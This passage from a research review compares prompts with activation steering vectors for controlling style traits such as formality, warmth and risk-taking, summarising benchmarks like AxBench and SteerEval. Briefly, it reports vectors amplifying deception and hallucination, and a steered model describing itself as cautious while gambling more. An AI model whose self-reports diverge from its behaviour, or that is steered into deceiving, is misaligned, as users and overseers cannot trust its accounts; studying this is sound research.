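where τ is the level the user wants and the software has scaled both numbers to run from 0 to 1. Overshooting now counts as an error, just like falling short.

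The score exists only once the reply is finished, which is too late to correct it. So the researchers train a value function V, a small neural network that looks at the activation h partway through a reply and predicts the final score. Its training examples are complete replies that a separate scoring model has graded. At each point t in a reply, V learns to predict a mixture of its own later predictions and the actual final score r:

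G_t = (1 − λ) Σₙ λⁿ⁻¹ V(h_t₊ₙ) + λᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ r

Here n runs from 1 to T − t − 1, where T is the length of the reply, and λ (unrelated to the one that scales a phrase) is 0.9. Suppose that three tokens before the end, the next two predictions are 0.5 and 0.6 and the final score is 0.8. Their weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, so the training target for V at that point is about 0.75.

While the model writes, the software uses V to edit the activation in the last layer:

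h becomes h − α∇(V(h) − τ)²

In this formula, α scales each correction, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing h increases the error fastest. The edit is −2α(V(h) − τ)∇V(h), so its strength depends on the gap between the prediction and the target. If the target is 0.5 and V predicts 0.9, the software pushes the score down. At 0.6 it pushes a quarter as hard, assuming ∇V(h) is the same, and at 0.3 it pushes the score up. It repeats the edit until the prediction is close enough to the target.

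Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested Pre-Control on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. For chat, each target was a set of five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For programming questions, the scores covered qualities such as readability and style. The researchers set aside replies that already matched the target and counted how many of the rest each method brought to exactly the right five scores. These are the percentages for Llama:

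| Method | Chat: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | Chat: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | Code: all 3 | Code: all 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the scores | 5.4 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Fixed vector (ITI) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 6.8 |
| Value function that only pushes scores up (Re-Control) | 5.4 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Several vectors trained to avoid conflicts (MAT-Steer) | 5.2 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 16.7 |
| Pre-Control | 8.0 | 6.6 | 17.5 | 30.7 |

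Pre-Control also came first in all four tests on Phi-4-mini, scoring 8.3 to 26.2 percent, compared with 2.2 to 9.5 percent for prompting. The paper reports an improvement of up to 5.1 times over the best baseline, but that figure matches the comparison with prompting in the last column. Against the strongest competitor in each test, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times.

Matching all five scores exactly is hard, and even at its best Pre-Control failed more than two thirds of the time. Some of its gains in average distance from the target were also small. For the first chat target, Llama's replies were 2.19 points away without any control, 2.17 with a prompt and 2.16 with Pre-Control. The gain was much larger for the hardest code target, all 2s, where the distance fell from 2.95 without control to 2.85 with a prompt and 1.95 with Pre-Control.

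The comparison also favours Pre-Control because its value function was trained to predict scores from the same model that graded the results. A prompt that asks for "complexity 2" relies on the language model's own interpretation of complexity, which may be just as reasonable but is counted as an error where it differs from the grader's. Some of the targets are also unrealistic, since few people would ask for an answer that is only 3 out of 4 for correctness. A test of warmth or formality with human raters would give better evidence of what users would notice.

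Results improved when the researchers put each reply back into the conversation and asked the model to answer the question again. Prompting caught up considerably in the second round and then levelled off, while Pre-Control kept improving in the third. Correcting towards a target doesn't strictly require access to activations. Textoshop does a simple version of this by prompting repeatedly until the text is the right length, which works because software can count words. For warmth or formality, somebody first has to build a scorer whose levels match what readers perceive.

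## Can one trait be changed without moving others?

A formality control can produce exactly the requested level of formality and still make an email longer, colder or harder to read. A user who wanted to change only the formality then has to fix the rest. Comparing methods by their side effects requires a measure that separates these from miscalibration, which is missing the requested level.

### Texts as points

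Chang and colleagues built such a measure by treating every text as a point in what they call a goal-space. Each trait is an axis from 0 to 1. A request is a move from the original text, z₀, to a target, z*, and the model's rewrite lands at some point ẑ. The steering error is the distance between the target and the rewrite:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality. The user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and keep the formality the same, but the model returns a rewrite that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality. The rewrite misses by 0.1 on difficulty and 0.3 on formality, so the error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32.

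To find out what kind of error it is, Chang and colleagues split the miss in two:

miscalibration = (part of z* − ẑ along the requested move) / ‖z* − z₀‖

side-effect share = (part of z* − ẑ at right angles to the requested move) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The user asked for a move of 0.4 and the rewrite fell 0.1 short, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved 0.3 along the requested axis and 0.3 sideways, a total distance of about 0.42, so the side-effect share is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. This share is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual moves, here 45 degrees. Because the formula divides by the distance the text moved, even a tiny move can score 1 if it is entirely sideways.

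### A test with 2,048 rewrites

Chang and colleagues used four traits that a formula can measure: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Their formality score, for example, weighs nouns, adjectives and articles against pronouns, verbs and adverbs. They took 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, and set 32 goals for each. Each goal was to change three of the four traits. The prompts named those three, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

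Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median side-effect share was 0.718, about the same as for the rewrite in the example. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but they caused nearly as many side effects as smaller models.

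The side-effect share of 0.718 probably overstates how much the model changed traits the user hadn't mentioned. When a request names three traits, changing them in the wrong proportions also counts as a side effect. If someone asks for a much longer and slightly more formal text and gets equal increases in length and formality, the share rises even though no other trait changed.

Comparing two kinds of request gives clearer evidence that traits are linked. When Llama-3.3-70B was prompted to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, its error was 0.404. The error rose to 0.535 when it was prompted to change them in opposite directions, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. The formulas don't impose this link, since long words and sentences make a text harder to read whatever its mix of nouns and pronouns.

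### Attempts to remove the side effects

Chang and colleagues tried to reduce side effects through prompting. They told Llama-3.1-8B not to change anything else, listed specific edits, or had it plan its edits first. The best prompt lowered miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe with all of them.

Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and software keeps the one closest to the target, worked better. With four versions, the small Llama reached an error of 0.404, lower than any model's error on a single attempt, including GPT-4.1's 0.429. The model can therefore write text close to the target, but it rarely does so in a single attempt. Each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so further gains require generating many more versions. The method also needs a reliable score for every trait, including those that should not change.

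Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This test was easier because it measured only difficulty and formality, and each request involved just one of them. The figures are averages.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
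| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

A model that returns the text unchanged has a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects. The untrained Llama was close to that, and it copied the original word for word in 13.2 percent of cases. Training on the full error made it much more accurate at carrying out the request but slightly increased side effects. Training only against side effects nearly eliminated them, but left the requested trait further from its target than returning the text unchanged would have.

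Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two traits more independent, because the side-effect share became almost the same for requests that moved the traits together and requests that moved them apart. But the gap closed mainly because side effects got worse for requests that moved the traits together, where the share rose from 0.216 to 0.322. For requests that moved them apart, the share fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

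### Friendly but less professional

Most people ask a chatbot to be friendly rather than to change how varied its vocabulary is. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 words like "friendly", collected from the prompts in 125 research papers. Their eight models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The results are therefore more recent than those of Chang and colleagues, though they don't cover the labs' largest models.

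Each model answered the same message with and without an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response". The two replies were about the same length. An LLM judge then decided which reply showed more of a different style, such as professionalism. If friendliness had no effect on professionalism, the friendly reply would win half the time. On average, an instruction for one style moved the win rate for another by 16.6 percentage points.

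Many of these shifts are harmless, since few people would object to a friendly reply that is also polite, but others could surprise a developer. In everyday conversation, for example, "friendly" made replies significantly less professional on six of the eight models. On Gemma 4 31B, the friendly reply won only 16 percent of the comparisons for professionalism.

Cho and colleagues looked at the wording to see why. On a smaller Gemma 4 model, friendly replies added words like "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and good wishes. These additions make the reply both friendlier and less businesslike. For such pairs of traits, it may be impossible for any method to change one without affecting the other, because both depend on the same words.

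The effects also depend on which style the user asks for. Asking for a helpful reply made it more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing reply made it less helpful. A designer therefore can't assume that two sliders are compatible after testing only one.

### Two dials in one prompt

Side effects matter even more when a user wants to set two traits at once. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three open models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write with one or two traits set to one of five levels, from 0 to 4. They paired traits that people can easily tell apart: humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. The models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into text.

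For each trait, GPT-4.1 compared the five versions in pairs, which gave a ranking to set against the requested order. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the rank correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.9. The researchers measured this with the trait on its own, with a second trait held at a fixed level, and with the second trait's level varying at random. The results ranged from almost no interference to a collapse:

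| Trait (second trait) | Task and model | Alone | Second fixed | Second varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality (assertiveness) | Stories, Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Humour (persuasiveness) | Arguments, Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Humour (persuasiveness) | Data to text, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Clarity (politeness) | Stories, Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Clarity (politeness) | Arguments, Llama 3.2 11B | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

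Gemma controlled formality almost perfectly alongside assertiveness, but it lost most of its control over clarity when the prompt also mentioned politeness. In the same stories, its control over politeness fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.86 with clarity fixed. Llama couldn't produce arguments in the right order of clarity even without a second trait, so that row can't show whether a second trait interferes.

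Holding the second trait constant disrupted control of the first almost as much as varying it did. If the only problem were that clarity rose and fell with politeness, holding politeness constant should have left the order of the clarity levels intact. The extra instruction seems to interfere, much as long lists of rules do. This is mildly encouraging for prompting, because models that follow instructions better should be affected less, and Qwen and Gemma were affected much less than Llama in most of the tests.

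### Why adding vectors can interfere

A programmer can add a formality vector and a warmth vector to the same activation, each with its own coefficient, and the two don't compete for the model's attention as written instructions do. But the vectors may overlap, in which case changing one coefficient can affect both traits.

The formality vector from earlier, (2, 0, −1), and an invented warmth vector, (−1, 2, 0), have a cosine similarity of −0.4, as they might if the warm examples were also rather casual. Adding the warmth vector once therefore cancels 0.4 of the formality vector. A developer can prevent this by adding 0.4 times the formality vector to the warmth vector. The result, (−0.2, 2, −0.4), is at right angles to formality, but it pushes only 84 percent as far in the original warmth direction. If the replies felt warm because they were casual, readers may notice the loss.

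Steering one trait can move others when their learned directions overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for different personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness, are correlated. Forcing all the directions to be at right angles reduced the overlap but substantially weakened the steering. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), adding up separately trained vectors made the text incoherent before it changed the personality much. Training the vectors in sequence greatly reduced the overlap and kept the text coherent at higher strengths.

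*PERSONA* (2026) also found overlap between its vectors for "nervous" and "careless", perhaps because texts about anxious people often describe them as distracted. But the side effects of combining such vectors were predictable, so a developer could plan for them. The developer would still have to measure each pair and correct for its side effects, and this wouldn't cover cases like Hewitt's, where the sum of two vectors steered the model toward an unrelated third task.

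### Pushing only where it matters

MAT-Steer, a method from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, reduces conflicts by deciding separately for each token how much of each vector to add:

h becomes h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ · h + bₜ)

Each attribute t has its own vector vₜ and its own gate Gₜ, a small classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the word "harmed" makes a biased answer more likely, so the bias gate's output should be high at that word and near 0 at "the". If the bias gate is at 0.9 and the helpfulness gate is at 0.1, the software adds 0.9 times the bias vector and 0.1 times the helpfulness vector to the activation, then rescales the result to the activation's original length.

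The software learns the vectors and gates together. The main objective makes the steered activations of bad replies resemble the activations of good ones. Three penalties discourage steering activations that are already good, opening many gates at once, and learning overlapping vectors. The overlap penalty is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between every pair of vectors, and this sum is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other.

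MAT-Steer, using a single set of controls on Llama-3.1-8B, raised accuracy from 49.9 to 61.9 percent on a truthfulness test, from 48.1 to 57.6 percent on a toxicity test, and from 51.8 to 60.3 percent on a bias test. Putting worked examples in the prompt gave 55.3, 51.3 and 56.5 percent, and fine-tuning also did worse than MAT-Steer on all three. When Nguyen and colleagues added the penalties one at a time to the main objective, the overlap penalty improved truthfulness by 0.6 points and the penalty on opening many gates by 2.9. Choosing where to apply the vectors seems to have helped more than making them geometrically independent.

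They also tested written replies on the five qualities that Zhang, Ye and colleagues used as targets, from helpfulness to verbosity. GPT-4 rated MAT-Steer's replies above those from prompts with examples 67.6 percent of the time. But the reply with the higher average score won, even if it scored lower on some qualities. The test also rewards higher scores on every quality, while a user who needs independence wants to change one trait and keep the others the same. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues set exact targets instead, MAT-Steer usually missed them.

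### A cautious description and a cautious choice

What looks like one trait is sometimes two. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards or away from risk. They measured the models' self-reports on two personality questionnaires and their choices in two gambling games, one about turning over cards and the other about pumping up a balloon before it bursts. They used the same vector at the same strength for the questionnaires and the games.

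The researchers compared nine ways of making the vector and measured each effect against the effects of random vectors. They counted an effect if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random vectors.

Vectors made from descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure", passed this test in 31 of 40 combinations on the questionnaires but in none of 40 in the games. Vectors made from the models' own choices in a game passed in all 16 combinations in the games, with a median effect of 42 standard deviations, but had little effect on the questionnaires. Only 7 percent of their effect in one game carried over to the other.

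Vectors made from game instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, affected both answers and choices. But much of their effect on choices came from a general push towards larger quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed this push and other surface cues from the vectors, only 32 percent of the effect on choices remained.

They then combined one vector that affected choices with one that affected answers. When both vectors pointed towards risk, or both away from it, answers and choices moved together in 91 percent of cases. When one vector was reversed, answers and choices moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases, so a model could describe itself as cautious while gambling more.

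This is the strongest evidence here that vectors can change two things separately, but a user would not want a slider labelled "cautious" to work this way. Someone who made the slider from personality descriptions and checked it with a questionnaire would think it worked. The same may be true of prompts, since the nine methods ranked in a similar order with prompts as with vectors. The experiment covers only risk-taking in fairly small models, and each choice was a single decision, not a long task.

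### Are learned controls more independent than prompts?

Research on prompts and research on vectors mostly measure different things. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Labroo and colleagues tested steering vectors. Xu and colleagues compared prompts with vectors, but only for one concept at a time, and they list combinations of concepts as a gap in their work. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering for one safety goal, such as reducing bias, changes other safety behaviours, rather than how changing warmth affects formality. The eleven side effects in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* are losses of general quality and safety, not unrequested changes of style.

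Cho and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. For each model and type of conversation, they picked one pair of traits where prompting for the first had an unwanted effect on the second, such as "friendly" making replies less professional. They then tried four fixes. The simplest was a longer prompt, "Please be friendly but professional." The second kept the original prompt and added a steering vector for professionalism. The other two trained the model on replies to the longer prompt, so that it would write that way when asked only to be friendly.

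| Repair | Change in requested style (points) | Change in other style (points) | Other style repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | −13.5 | +28.5 | 87.5% |
| Steering vector | −21.9 | +19.2 | 50.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | −26.9 | +29.8 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −22.1 | +26.6 | 83.3% |

Every repair weakened the style the user had asked for, but the longer prompt weakened it least and succeeded most often. The comparison isn't quite even, because the prompt's figures include two commercial models that the researchers couldn't steer or train. They also steered with a simple averaged vector, without gates or training against overlap. Because the friendliness always came from a prompt, the test doesn't show whether a friendliness vector would have made the replies less professional.

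None of these studies shows that learned controls move other traits less than prompts do, and the one rough comparison favours prompts. Researchers could test this properly with goal-space, which needs only the text before and after a change, whatever caused it. They could give the same 2,048 goals to a prompted model and to one with four well-made vectors, tune both until they changed the requested traits by the same amount, and compare how far the other traits moved. Without that matching, a vector at very low strength would look independent only because it did almost nothing.

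## Which method controls behaviour better on the same test?

Prompts usually control behaviour better than learned controls when researchers test both on the same task and score them the same way. Learned controls do almost as well, and sometimes slightly better, when the target is a broad trait such as extraversion, but they do much worse when it is an exact phrase or a particular person. The size of the gap also depends on the design of the test, including who wrote the prompt.

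### Working a concept into an answer

AxBench, from January 2025, tests whether a model can answer an ordinary request while bringing in an unrelated concept. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, so many of them are things no user would ask for, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment".

GPT-4o-mini grades each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the request, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

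score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero. In one example, Gemma was prompted to include enjoyable experiences in its reply to a request to explain natural selection. It compared nature to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge gave the reply 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two, so its overall score was 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

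These are the average scores over the two sets of concepts for each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a small trained edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

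Prompting scored highest overall, though it averaged less than half of the maximum score. The three methods that Wu and colleagues class as fine-tuning came next. Prompting tied with LoReFT on the smaller model and led overall because its score rose by half on the larger one, while the other methods' scores rose little or fell. The best trained vector scored almost as high as an adapter.

The sparse autoencoders did so badly that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected the features were mislabelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, they relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". If a feature was active mainly in posts with one tag, they labelled it with that tag. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. Then they tested each feature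 on 20 requests, using some to choose the steering strength and the rest to score it.

On Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the sites scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA adapters. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran 100 random features with their old labels through the same test, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. Better features and labels, rather than an easier test, therefore seem to explain most of the improvement.

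However, the LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train adapters for the new tags, which are simpler. Prompts scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, so adapters might have too. Their method also picks topics that have a good feature, whereas a user starts with a topic that may not have one. They couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the method.

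The rebuttal makes a good case that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders, but prompting still performs best, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Broad traits and exact words

AxBench mixes broad and narrow concepts, which makes it hard to see where vectors fail. Xu and colleagues designed SteerEval (March 2026) to test three levels of specificity separately: broad trait, manner and exact wording. Each level has 24 targets, drawn equally from personality, sentiment and language features. For enthusiasm, the most specific target is to include the word "hooray".

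The scoring follows AxBench, with grades from 0 to 4. These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B, calculated from the detailed scores:

| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
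| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

In their text, Xu and colleagues report that the score for difference in means falls from 2.76 to 0.07. These figures differ slightly from their detailed scores but show the same pattern. Difference in means controls manner nearly as well as it controls a broad trait, but it fails almost completely on exact wording, where it scores about the same as no steering.

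The coefficients show this failure too. For difference in means, the search for the best strength chose a coefficient of 1 on 18 of the 24 exact-wording targets, but never less than 3 on the broad traits. Apparently the vector could not make the model produce the word at any strength, so the search selected one that did little harm.

Training the vector helps, but less on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B than on Gemma. On exact wording, trained vectors averaged about 1.0 on each of those two models, compared with 1.92 on Gemma. On broad traits, they scored within 0.1 of a plain prompt on all three models. Adding three examples to the prompt then put prompting clearly ahead on Qwen and Llama, but not on Gemma.

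Xu and colleagues suggest that specificity helps explain AxBench's results, since many of the concepts it tests are narrow. If so, the results apply poorly to a warmth slider and better to a request for a particular topic or phrase.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar divide with different targets. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, using an averaged vector for each, and compared this method with a one-line prompt that began "You are" and described the character. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

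| Type of behaviour | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. That fits the results for public figures, but missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Llama scores 89.1 on Marie Curie when prompted, so it already contains enough knowledge about her, and writing "hooray" takes no special knowledge. Among Bas and Novak's formatting targets, vectors also worked well for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt for capital letters. In both studies, vectors did well when many different wordings would count as success, and had trouble when the text had to include particular content.

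A developer can't easily tell in advance which vectors will work. Bas and Novak tested whether a bigger gap between the positive and negative examples predicted better steering, and found almost no correlation (−0.045) across the 50 behaviours. Adding examples helped more, because it allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

### What stronger steering costs

Steering with a vector can make a model express a trait more strongly than a prompt does but score no better overall, because the rest of the answer suffers. On SteerEval's broad personality targets, a difference-in-means vector on Gemma scored 3.16 for expressing the trait, against 2.57 for a plain prompt. It scored lower for following the user's request, at 3.28 against 3.83, and the combined scores were nearly equal.

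Bas and Novak found much heavier losses. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all their trials, including those with coefficients near the maximum of 20, where coherence approached zero, so a sensible coefficient would probably do considerably better.

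Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian give the clearest account of this trade-off in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025; final version at EACL, March 2026). They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. For each text property, such as sentiment or readability, they made an averaged vector from about 100 pairs of texts and applied it at strengths from −5 to 5.

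Most of their scores come from small classifiers and formulas. As a check, they had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. Here are its ratings for readability steering, where positive strengths push towards simpler language:

| Strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
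| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

A strength of 0.5 makes the summaries as simple as they will get. Higher strengths make them no simpler and eventually ruin the text. The strength can go further in the other direction, where −1 makes the summaries much more complex with little damage to the text. The usable range here is about −1 to 1.

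Summaries can become false before they become unreadable. One news article said Finnair had faced criticism after wrongly denying that it flew over Ukraine when another airline's plane crashed there. Llama 3.2 1B, steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Braun and colleagues found such inventions more often when steering sentiment, which concerns a summary's content, than when steering readability, which concerns its style. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering vector.

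This finding casts doubt on one of Bas and Novak's results. Hallucination was among the behaviours their vectors amplified most, by over 60 points more than prompting did. They take this as a sign that vectors can easily bring out such failings, but if strong steering in almost any direction makes a model invent things, some of the increase may come from general damage to the model's output. Braun and colleagues had much less success with toxicity, which models learn to avoid in safety training. Vectors alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that wrecked the text.

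### Using a prompt and a vector together

Braun and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that prompting preserves quality but gives weaker control than steering. On news articles, the small Llama's summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimistic viewpoints raised it to 0.27. The vector raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2, so it beat the prompt only at the higher strength, where the quality of summaries usually begins to suffer.

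Prompting controlled readability as well as the vector did, or better. The same model's ordinary summaries read at about a grade 12.6 level. Prompting for simple language lowered this to 10.4, and the vector lowered it to 10.2. Prompting for complex language raised it to 15.2, while the vector raised it only to 14.3, even at a strength of −2. In larger models, steering and prompting had about the same effect.

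Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the best results. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment by about half a point in either direction, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Summaries lose little quality at 0.5, so adding a prompt lets the developer avoid the more damaging strengths. But in topic steering at strengths above 1, the prompt and vector together damaged summaries more than the vector alone. Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at any token where the activation already went beyond the average positive example, which protected quality but weakened control.

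A developer could use this combination for a warmth slider by adding a short instruction and a gentle vector whenever the user moves the slider. The vector may not be necessary, though, because Braun and colleagues tested only one phrase for each direction, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints", and a more emphatic phrase might have narrowed the gap somewhat.

The summaries also provide some evidence that both methods have few side effects. Prompts and vectors at moderate strengths left the other measured properties mostly unchanged, except that toxicity vectors made sentiment more negative. This doesn't favour either method, and the study didn't measure closely related traits such as friendliness and professionalism.

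### Who wrote the prompt and who tuned the vector

"Prompting" means something different in each study. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph for every concept, often with examples. Its instructions were to make the model mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". Bas and Novak used one line, and Braun and colleagues added a few words to a request for a summary. These differences probably affected the results. Prompting won most decisively in AxBench, where the prompts were the most elaborate, while Braun and colleagues, who used the shortest additions, called it weaker.

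The AxBench prompt is also more detailed than anything most people would type. Someone who wants every answer to mention enjoyable experiences is unlikely to write a paragraph explaining how to work them into an answer about the weather. AxBench therefore shows what a carefully written prompt can do, while Bas and Novak's test is closer to ordinary use. Their one-line prompts still scored almost 90 on public figures and character types, so the advantage of prompts on specific targets doesn't depend on elaborate writing.

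AxBench helped vectors in a different way, by letting each one use the best of its 14 strengths, while the prompt had one attempt per request. Testing the chosen strength on separate requests keeps lucky replies during selection from inflating the vector's score. But the choice is noisy because it relies on only five requests scored on a three-point scale, and a poor choice lowers the vector's score.

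In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say they used a single strength for all features. The two studies differ more in how many requests they used to choose the strength. The low scores of the 100 random features suggest that the number of requests matters less than picking the right feature.

The trained vectors had a more serious handicap. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues chose training settings for vectors such as ReFT-r1 by how well the vectors recognised concepts rather than how well they produced them. Later vectors trained and tuned for steering beat difference in means by a wider margin. AxBench's ranking therefore reflects the vectors of early 2025 and understates what vectors can do.

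The studies also did little to find the best place in the model to steer. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for every behaviour and acknowledge that other layers might suit some behaviours better. Xu and colleagues used one layer per model, and Braun and colleagues chose theirs by rule of thumb. A company building a real control would search more widely, which gives some reason to expect better steering results than these, though it would also put more work into the prompt.

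### What the judges reward

AxBench's relevance grade measures only whether a reply is on the topic of the request, not whether it's correct or informative. A steered model that invents facts about the right subject can still get full marks. Braun and colleagues found that strong steering causes such inventions while prompting hardly affects quality, so AxBench may overrate steering vectors. AxBench also limits replies to 128 tokens, so it misses anything that would go wrong later.

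The harmonic mean can also be too high. Jørgensen and Hansen asked Gemma how to say "good evening" in French, with an alcohol feature turned up. The reply was "Bonsoir", followed by a warning to drink responsibly. A user would probably think the warning was a bug, yet the reply scored 1.5, the same as the explanation of natural selection that compared nature to an artist.

In other cases the judge missed the concept. With a bird feature turned up, Gemma described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" whose parents were thrushes, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept, so the reply's overall score was also 0. The judge also gave 0 for the concept when a feature for Spain made the model write its code comment in Spanish. These errors make steering look less effective than it was, at least if the test is whether it had any effect. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial with Danish students,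 who tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the AI judge. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

Bas and Novak's judge has a different weakness. It scores the trait separately from coherence and relevance, so a reply that is extraverted in every sentence but never answers the question could earn a high trait score. Steering's 2.9-point lead on personality in their test may therefore disappear under a combined score like SteerEval's.

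Few of these tests show much about how well a method sets a trait to a chosen level. AxBench and SteerEval use the strength with the best overall score, and a prompt or vector that always produced maximum warmth could do well on both. They compare how reliably each method produces a trait, and SteerEval also compares specificity, but neither tests whether "slightly warmer" and "much warmer" produce different amounts of warmth.

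### The missing models and the missing user

All the steered models in these comparisons are open. Most have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion. Bas and Novak included GPT-4, but only with prompts, because outsiders cannot access its activations.

Prompting has so far benefited more than steering from larger models. In AxBench, prompting improved greatly between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, while the performance of difference in means didn't change. Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors also work better on larger models and degrade them less, but that prompting gains even more. Prompts would probably keep their lead in frontier models, which follow instructions far better than any of these, but this is a guess, because stronger models may also tolerate stronger steering.

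None of these benchmarks measures user effort. The researchers have already decided what the model should do and described it exactly, and in AxBench another model writes the prompt. Every test is a single exchange, so nobody has to repeat an instruction, notice that the model has stopped following it, or move a slider back after overshooting. The SteerEval scores, 3.10 out of 4 for a prompt and 2.56 for the trained vector, don't account for the time it takes to write the prompt or for the fact that a user could apply the vector, once it exists, with one click.

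## Why does a prompt often beat a steering vector?

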